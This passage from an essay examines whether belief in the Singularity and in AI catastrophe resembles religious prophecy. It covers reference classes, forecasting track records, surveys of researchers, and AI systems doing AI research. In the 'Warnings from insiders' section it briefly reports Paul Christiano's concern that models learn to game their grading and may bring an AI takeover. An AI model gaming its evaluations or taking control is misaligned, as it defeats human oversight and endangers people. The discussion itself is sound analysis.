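Critics can also argue from the likeness to religion without any theory of motives. Prophets have often predicted a transformed world that has not arrived. A forecaster who takes the "outside view" ignores the details of a case and uses the success rate of a group of similar past cases, called a reference class.

In *Reference class of the unclassreferenceable*, the LessWrong user taw (2010) applied this method to the Singularity. According to taw, beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil, form a huge class with a "consistent 0% success rate", as do beliefs in nearly omnipotent beings. On that basis, taw gave the Singularity a very low probability and invited readers to find a class in which it did better.

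Cegłowski explained why someone might trust the outside view over an argument they can't answer. He imagined visitors in funny robes coming to your door to say that a UFO will arrive in two years. After an hour they have convinced you completely, but they live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and all your experience suggests they are a cult. He cited an essay in support, in which Alexander described reading crackpot histories as a young man. Each one convinced him, and so did each rebuttal, until he noticed that the histories contradicted one another and stopped trusting his own sense of conviction. Cegłowski called belief in superintelligence "Religion 2.0" because it lets atheists imagine building a God instead of believing in one. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (June 2026) presented his talk to new readers.

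His advice is sensible for people who cannot judge the arguments, but the talk opens with a case in which somebody had to judge them. In 1945 physicists at Los Alamos asked whether the first atomic bomb might set the atmosphere on fire. They too were clever people in a remote compound, discussing the end of the world. They calculated that there was a satisfactory margin of safety. Cegłowski says they could trust the result because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well, and he thinks nobody understands minds to that standard. If he is right, people should be very unsure about AI, rather than confident that nothing will happen.

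A record of no successes does not justify a probability of zero either. A standard formula, the rule of succession, puts the chance of success on the next trial at (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), where *s* is the number of successes in *n* past trials. It assumes that the trials are alike and that every success rate was equally likely before they began. For 100 prophecies with no successes, the rule gives 1/102, or about 1 per cent. If the Singularity instead belongs with engineers' forecasts of new machines, and 30 out of 100 of those came true (again an invented figure), the rule gives 31/102, or about 30 per cent. The facts about AI are the same in both calculations, so the difference comes entirely from the choice of class.

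The size of the class matters too, as taw acknowledged in the comments. Three failures and no successes would give 20 per cent. taw also warned that past cases are almost never independent. A hundred preachers who all took their dates from the Book of Revelation may count as closer to one failed prophecy than to a hundred. Even a 1 per cent chance of everyone dying is not negligible.

### Choosing the reference class

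The commenter Roko argued that the method works because things that look alike usually share hidden features, and those features determine what happens. Simple category boundaries also make it harder for forecasters to fool themselves. But a case can resemble several things at once. For example, taw had also dismissed cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, because it promises very long life as religions do. Another commenter grouped it with heart transplants and CPR, which also bring people back from what once counted as death, but then objected to his own comparison because the heart is a pump and the brain is not.

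Yudkowsky called this "reference class tennis". He answered taw with the class of beliefs that the future will be just like the past, which he also scored at zero. A sceptical reader replied that the world has far more cranks than Einsteins or Wright brothers, and that a person without expertise cannot tell a sound technical argument from a clever false one.

In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky tried to identify when predicting from similar past cases works. In one experiment, people who planned their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who only named a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. Asking when they finished last year would have given a better prediction than planning, and Yudkowsky thinks this is because the task is much the same each year. He doesn't think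 self-improving AI belongs in the same category as the apocalypse in the Book of Daniel.

The economist Robin Hanson took an outside view and reached nearly the opposite conclusion from taw. His reference class was four past changes in the pace of growth. Animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the number of human hunters every 230,000 years and the number of farmers every 860 years, and the industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. He extrapolated to an economy that would double every week or two, which most people would call a Singularity. Yudkowsky suggested a class with only two members, the origin of life and the arrival of human designers, but he preferred to make vague predictions by reasoning about causes.

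Hanson objected that he had never tried to end the discussion. He thought the inside and outside views differ only in degree. Outside views rely on surface features that people already know to be useful, while inside views rely on longer chains of inference and less familiar concepts. He asked for the track record of the concepts Yudkowsky relied on, such as "intelligence" and "self-improving". That is a fair request, and answering it would settle more than further argument over which reference class to use.

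*Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, an older post to a transhumanist mailing list, sets a stricter standard, which is that a forecaster should be able to look up the cases in an existing source, because people who gather them from memory will recall whatever suits their thesis. Prophecies of doom come close to meeting this standard, since Thelot's essay for the Social Science Research Council points to a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted dates for an apocalypse.

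However, anyone alive to read that list would find an unbroken record of failure whether the danger of extinction was large or small. As *Memetic Judo #1* observes, humanity can go extinct only once, and nobody would be left to update the list. This only partly excuses the prophets, since the causes they named, such as the return of Christ, also failed to appear. It doesn't help Kurzweil, because if a prophecy of paradise had come true, there would be plenty of witnesses.

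Forecasters can also avoid prophecies. Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI* describes an estimate based on how long people had been trying to build AI that would transform the world, how much they had invested and their lack of success so far. It gave an 8 per cent chance of such AI by 2036 and 20 per cent by 2100. These figures were not near zero, even though the estimate predates today's systems and ignored the details of the technology.

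### Hughes's warning signs

Hughes was more careful by the time he wrote his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He still compared the Singularity with the Rapture, but he now said the comparison could not settle whether a danger was real. He thought few people can consider the end of the world without some millenarian bias, and he advised them to check for four kinds. Utopian optimism and apocalyptic pessimism distort people's estimates of the odds. Fatalism is the belief that nothing people do will matter, and messianism is the belief that one person, group or project has a unique role in saving the world.

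Kurzweil shows the optimism Hughes describes, and some of the fatalism when he insists that wars and depressions never slowed the trends he charts. Yudkowsky shows the pessimism in his near-certainty of doom, but his present politics fit Hughes's diagnosis less well. Hughes regards indifference to politics as a symptom, and he recommends regulating whole fields of technology instead of blaming particular scientists or firms. Yudkowsky's campaign for a worldwide ban is much closer to that advice than to passive waiting.

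Hughes acknowledges that finding a bias doesn't prove an error. People who feared the end of the world during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had good reason. He also discusses the Y2K bug. Old software stored years as two digits, and engineers worried that computers would take 2000 for 1900 and fail. Some Christians saw a sign of the End Times, and survivalists bought generators and guns. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on their systems, and 1 January 2000 passed quietly. Many analysts credit the repairs, though whether all that spending was needed is still disputed. On a list of apocalyptic dates, Y2K looks like one more false alarm, so someone taking the outside view can count a prevented disaster as evidence that there was never any danger.

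Fear can also misdirect spending. Hughes argued that after the attacks of September 2001 the American government spent too much on bioterrorism and too little on natural epidemics, which were more likely and more deadly. About twelve years before Covid-19, he wondered whether the public was not yet frightened enough of new plagues.

Recent psychology research partly supports his worry about fatalism. Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, describes a study of how beliefs about the end of the world affect responses to threats such as climate change and AI. UBC's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* reports that people who thought divine forces control the apocalypse were less likely to support preventive measures. Yudkowsky expects human beings to cause the disaster and wants them to stop, so his pessimism lacks the belief that was linked to inaction.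 Religion doesn't always lead to passivity either. In *James Hughes on Apocalypticism and Millennialism*, written for fellow Mormons, Cannon (2008) found scriptural precedent for treating dire prophecies as warnings that people can act on.

### Escapism and the malaria nets

Horgan used the word "escapist" partly to complain about wasted effort. Yudkowsky had conceded that money spent on MIRI instead of mosquito nets might be wasted if there were no intelligence explosion, if the methods engineers develop for controlling weak AIs also worked on strong ones, or if every sufficiently advanced mind turned out to be good. He thought disaster was more likely, and he wanted MIRI to do the research that people in thirty years would desperately wish had begun thirty years earlier.

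Yudkowsky said the only question is which is more probable, a world that needs this research or one that doesn't. But it also matters whether the research would work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that disaster has a 50 per cent chance of killing 8 billion people, and that a research grant has one chance in a million of preventing it. The grant then saves 4,000 lives on average. If the same money spent on bed nets would save 1,000 children, the research is the better use of the money. If the grant has only one chance in ten million, it saves 400 lives on average and the nets are better. The comparison depends on the grant's real chance of preventing disaster, which nobody knows.

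Cegłowski calls it a parlour trick to multiply astronomical stakes by tiny probabilities. He says he remembers the reasoning from communism, when fixing the world always came before basic material comfort. He was criticizing Bostrom, who counts the happiness of unimaginable numbers of future minds. The objection is weaker against someone who thinks disaster is likely within decades, because the people who would die are already alive.

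MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) took Cegłowski's main concern to be distraction, ahead of how odd the movement looks from outside. He wanted programmers to think about surveillance and the power that machine learning gives to those who control it. He compared people who worry about superintelligence to atomic scientists so absorbed in whether they would ignite the atmosphere that they forgot they were making nuclear weapons. But the physicists at Los Alamos did need to check that risk, and doing so did not stop anyone from worrying about the bomb.

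## Predictions, surveys and AI systems since 2008

### The Maes-Garreau law

If a longing for immortality drives belief in the Singularity, it should influence the dates believers predict. Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, noticed that some of her colleagues seriously expected to download their minds into computers. She collected as many public predictions of this as she could find and compared each date with the year the forecaster would turn seventy. The roboticist Rodney Brooks writes in *Flesh and Machines* that the years matched in every case. Maes presented the idea in a 1993 talk, "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea", but she never wrote it up or kept the data, so nobody can check the result.

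Kevin Kelly turned her observation into a law in 2007, in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, a post on his blog The Technium. He named it after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, who had noticed the same hope attached to other technologies. The law holds that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the forecaster's own lifetime. Kelly gathered a set of Singularity predictions and found that half the forecasters would live to see the event if they all lived to 100. That is short of "most", even with a generous assumption about lifespan. A young person who expects the Singularity in twenty years also fits the law, whatever their reasons.

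Maes's original version is a better test because it links forecasts to the forecaster's age. If people place the Singularity just before their own deaths, a 30-year-old forecaster should put it about 50 years away and a 70-year-old about 10.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, checked this with a database of 257 predictions about AI, which researchers at Yudkowsky's institute had compiled from the literature since 1950. Ninety-five of them gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the midpoint where the forecaster gave a range. They could also estimate when the forecaster would die for 55 predictions. Under the heading "Nerds Don't Get Raptured", they reported that only 12 of these, or 22 per cent, fell within five years of the expected death. If the predictions were spread evenly over the thirty years on either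 side of the expected death, about 17 per cent would fall in that window, so the excess is small.

*The Maes-Garreau Law*, by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, reached the same conclusion by a different method. The group measured the correlation between forecasters' ages and how many years away they expected AI to be. The correlation would be close to −1 if everyone predicted AI for the end of their own life, but it was −0.017, which is almost zero.

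However, human-level AI would not by itself save anyone's life. Uploading and the Singularity might, and AI Impacts points out that the Maes-Garreau law may still hold for predictions about them. Maes's lost data concerned uploading. Kurzweil, born in 1948, dates the Singularity to 2045, when he would be 97, and he is trying hard to live that long. The evidence therefore counts against Horgan's diagnosis of AI forecasters in general, but it does not rule it out for Kurzweil.

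### Always twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala also tested the idea that forecasters always predict AI 15 to 25 years in the future. A forecaster who picks such a date can claim to be working on something important with little risk of being proved wrong during his career. This motive would be professional rather than religious. They found that 21 of 62 expert predictions (34 per cent) fell 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of 33 predictions by non-experts. Fifteen older predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. They concluded that experts' dates were no better than anyone else's.

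That comparison was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column for who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording how each person arrived at a date, in which "expert authority" was one possible entry. Kurzweil, Brooks, Moravec and I. J. Good were each counted as both expert and non-expert. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, accepted the correction and attributed the error to a misunderstanding over how he had coded the data.

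Armstrong then counted again, using four groups of forecasters. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a machine with human-level ability across the board.

| Forecasters | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The data are very sparse, as Armstrong said, but the tendency to predict AGI about twenty years ahead still appears after the correction. It is strongest among people who work on AGI. They may expect AGI soon because they want their work to matter, or they may have chosen the work because they already expected it soon. We can't tell which from these figures. Either way, the tendency is a reason to distrust anyone's precise date, including a sceptic's.

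### Dates that have passed

Vinge wrote in 1993 that within thirty years people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. The thirty years ran out in 2023, and the human era has not ended.

Critics more often cite Yudkowsky, whose early writings contain both targets and forecasts. In *Nanotechnology*, a message he wrote at 17, Yudkowsky (1996) put the Singularity in about 2025. He assumed that a brain performs 10¹⁷ operations per second and that the computers of the day managed 10¹². Closing that gap would take about 17 doublings, so at eighteen months each, computers would catch up with brains around 2021. After that the computers would do the research themselves. Their first doubling would take eighteen months, but once they ran twice as fast, the next would take nine, then four and a half, and so on. These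 times add up to 36 months, so computing power would become infinite three years after computers caught up with brains.

He told his reader that human history would end in less than thirty years, then a few lines later called the arguments for this "totally implausible". He explained that they were too optimistic because bacteria in a dish never grow to outweigh the world, and too pessimistic because bacteria can't think. The 2025 date was therefore a real forecast that failed, though not a very serious one.

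The dates 2005 and 2010 come from *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999), where Yudkowsky gave them as targets for building a self-improving AI and explicitly said they were not the most likely dates. In a message of September 1999, he guessed that other researchers would need until 2020 without him and said he would like to have it done by 2005, so it is a mistake to quote 2005 as his prediction.

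The plan does contain a forecast that went badly wrong. Yudkowsky was in a hurry because he expected nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom, to lead to a war that could wipe out humanity. He had given it a 95 per cent chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020, and by the time he wrote the plan he thought it might have at least an even chance of arriving by 2010. It still hasn't arrived. This is a serious error, since a 95 per cent range should be wrong only about once in twenty attempts. In January 2002 Yudkowsky predicted that the Singularity would come between 2005 and 2020, with 2008 to 2015 more likely, and that was wrong too.

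Neither forecast fits the pattern Maes noticed, in which the predicted event comes just before the forecaster's own death. Yudkowsky was 22 in January 2002, so even his latest date would have come when he was about 40, long before he could expect to die of old age. The nanotechnology forecast was also a fear, and it resembles his present warnings about AI more than it resembles Kurzweil's hopes. That resemblance troubles the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, he argued that Yudkowsky has shown a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions, because in his youth he announced that nanotechnology would probably kill everyone within about a decade and founded an organisation to prevent it. Garfinkel admitted that he had cherry-picked his examples.

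One reader replied that a mixed record is the "price of entry" for people who break new ground. Thinkers with cleaner records often have them because they never made a large claim, and many people who once dismissed Yudkowsky's worries have since moved towards his view. Garfinkel answered that originality and accuracy are separate virtues, and that it matters whether the risk is 5 per cent or 99. He seems to be right. Yudkowsky's record is a reason to hear his arguments and to discount his percentages. By 2016 Yudkowsky had stopped offering dates, and spoke to Horgan of working to "an unknown deadline".

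### What AI researchers fear

Horgan described the Singularity as the fantasy of a small band of enthusiasts, so it matters how many people who work on AI share the worry. The answer depends heavily on how the question is worded.

In 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at major conferences or in journals. One question asked for the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered that version gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high figures.

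In a newer and larger survey, Cian O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers to name the one thing about AI that most worried them. Three per cent named existential risk, which Intelligibberish reported under the headline *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026). The headline doesn't follow from the answers, because a researcher who gives extinction a 5 per cent chance may still worry most about surveillance or lost jobs, which are more likely or already happening. The same researchers could have produced the results of both surveys.

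Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of about 20,000 researchers invited to take the 2023 survey, but he declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them were written from an "AI-doomer" point of view. If others who shared his view also declined, the averages are too high. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the survey by noting that 15 per cent of those invited responded, against 4 per cent for the London survey. The comparison is fair, but both rates are low. Even if every researcher who did not respond to the 2023 invitation had answered zero, the mean would have been about 2.4 per cent instead of 16.2, which is still a high probability for the end of humanity.

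Self-selection can have a large effect on survey results. When the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience a similar question beforehand, the mean answer was 50.5 per cent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap partly to who chose to attend, and partly to changes in the wording and two years of progress in AI.

These figures do not show whether religious habits of mind influenced the answers. Petrova's work on end-of-world beliefs concerns the American public, and a link between apocalyptic belief and fear of AI in that group might not hold among engineers.

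### Warnings from insiders

By late 2026 some of the strongest warnings were coming from people who build AI or who invented its methods. Axios reported on 24 November that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. Forbes Australia reported the same month that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, had said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He worries that training rewards models for scoring well rather than helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's systems, said at the event that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew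 how to keep it under control.

The science writer Philip Ball had already given the sceptics' reply in Prospect in October, arguing that insiders share a culture and an interest. The point about culture is stronger. Many insiders learned to fear superintelligence before they had seen a machine that could write competent prose. The views of people who read the same essays, work in the same few buildings and marry into the same circle of friends are not independent, and a hundred such people may provide little more evidence than ten.

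Self-interest is harder to assess because it can give people reasons to exaggerate a danger or to play it down. A frightening product sounds powerful, which may please investors. But when employees say their company can't safely sell its best model, they are arguing for a decision that would reduce its revenue and perhaps the value of their own shares. Someone who has spent a career on a danger also has a reason to keep finding it, even without a financial motive.

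Ball's reply is a reason to give less weight to insiders' convictions, but laboratory staff have also seen how unreleased models behave in tests. Outsiders cannot discount those observations just by describing the culture of the people who made them, though they can ask to see the tests. Christiano's warning also has the merit of giving a date, although if the "high risk" has not come to pass by late 2029, that would only partly refute him.

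### Horgan's premises in 2026

Horgan's central premise, that nobody had deciphered the neural code, is still true. But in 2008 computers could not reliably tell a cat from a dog in a photograph, and they now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. In May 2026, The Decoder reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. The engineers who built such systems loosely borrowed the idea of a network of neurons, but they did not need to know how a brain encodes a thought.

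This undermines Horgan's argument as applied to machine intelligence, and it is a problem for Kurzweil's too. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* quotes Kurzweil as writing that hardware would not be enough and that the objective of reverse-engineering the brain was the "software of intelligence". He and Horgan disagreed about how soon neuroscience would explain intelligence, but both thought that intelligent machines depended on that explanation. Yudkowsky told Horgan in 2016 that he did not expect the first strong AIs to come out of neuroscience, and he looks right so far.

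Horgan's doubts about the brain's computing speed matter less than they seemed to. Suppose Steven Rose is correct about genes and hormones, and the brain performs a thousand times as many operations as we would estimate by counting spikes. Computers would then need ten more doublings to match it, a delay of fifteen years at eighteen months per doubling. That error would ruin a precise timetable, but it would not make the Singularity a fantasy unless the doublings stopped. Recent AI systems also acquired their abilities without anyone settling how many operations the brain performs.

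Frederick Hayes-Roth's forecast that computers would replace doctors, lawyers and pilots has still not come true, more than forty years after Horgan worked on his article. But such failures prove less than Horgan thought. Armstrong and Sotala argued in 2012 that engineers can often predict progress that comes from steady effort, or "grind", but can rarely predict an insight. As an example, they asked how anyone would estimate the time needed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture about prime numbers, and remarked that its age hinted that a solution was probably not close. The proof came in November 2026, with AI. If people can't foresee insights, past failures are a reason for wide uncertainty about dates, and a prediction that nothing will happen this century deserves the same suspicion as a prediction for 2030.

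Horgan's scepticism about uploading has held up. Nobody has copied a human mind into a computer, and people have not merged with their machines in the sense Kurzweil meant. Proving theorems does not obviously bring either closer, unless AI systems someday solve the neuroscience too. Kurzweil's deadline is 2045, so his prediction has not yet failed, but this part of his vision, which most resembles the Christian heaven, has made the least progress in the past eighteen years.

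### AI systems that do AI research

Good's intelligence explosion requires that machines improve AI and that their improvements make further ones easier to find. There is now some evidence on the first requirement. In 2008 the share of AI research and development led by AI would have been zero at any company. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February.

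The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and Claude worked under human supervision. Even if the estimate is exactly right, it measures who does the work, whereas Yudkowsky's *k* measures how much each advance adds to the next. An AI could lead all of a laboratory's research, and the intelligence explosion would still die out if good ideas became so scarce that each year's gain was half the last.

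The curve also has to flatten soon, whatever the value of *k*, because two doublings would take the share from 26 per cent to past 100. The effect on speed is also modest at this level. If Claude did its 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the remaining 74 per cent at their old pace, the whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). At a share of 90 per cent, it would go ten times as fast, so most of the possible acceleration depends on the work that people still lead.

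A better test would keep the number of researchers and the supply of chips roughly constant and check whether the improvement from each generation of models to the next kept growing. Laboratories have been adding chips, money and staff at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of their recent progress comes from AI improving AI.
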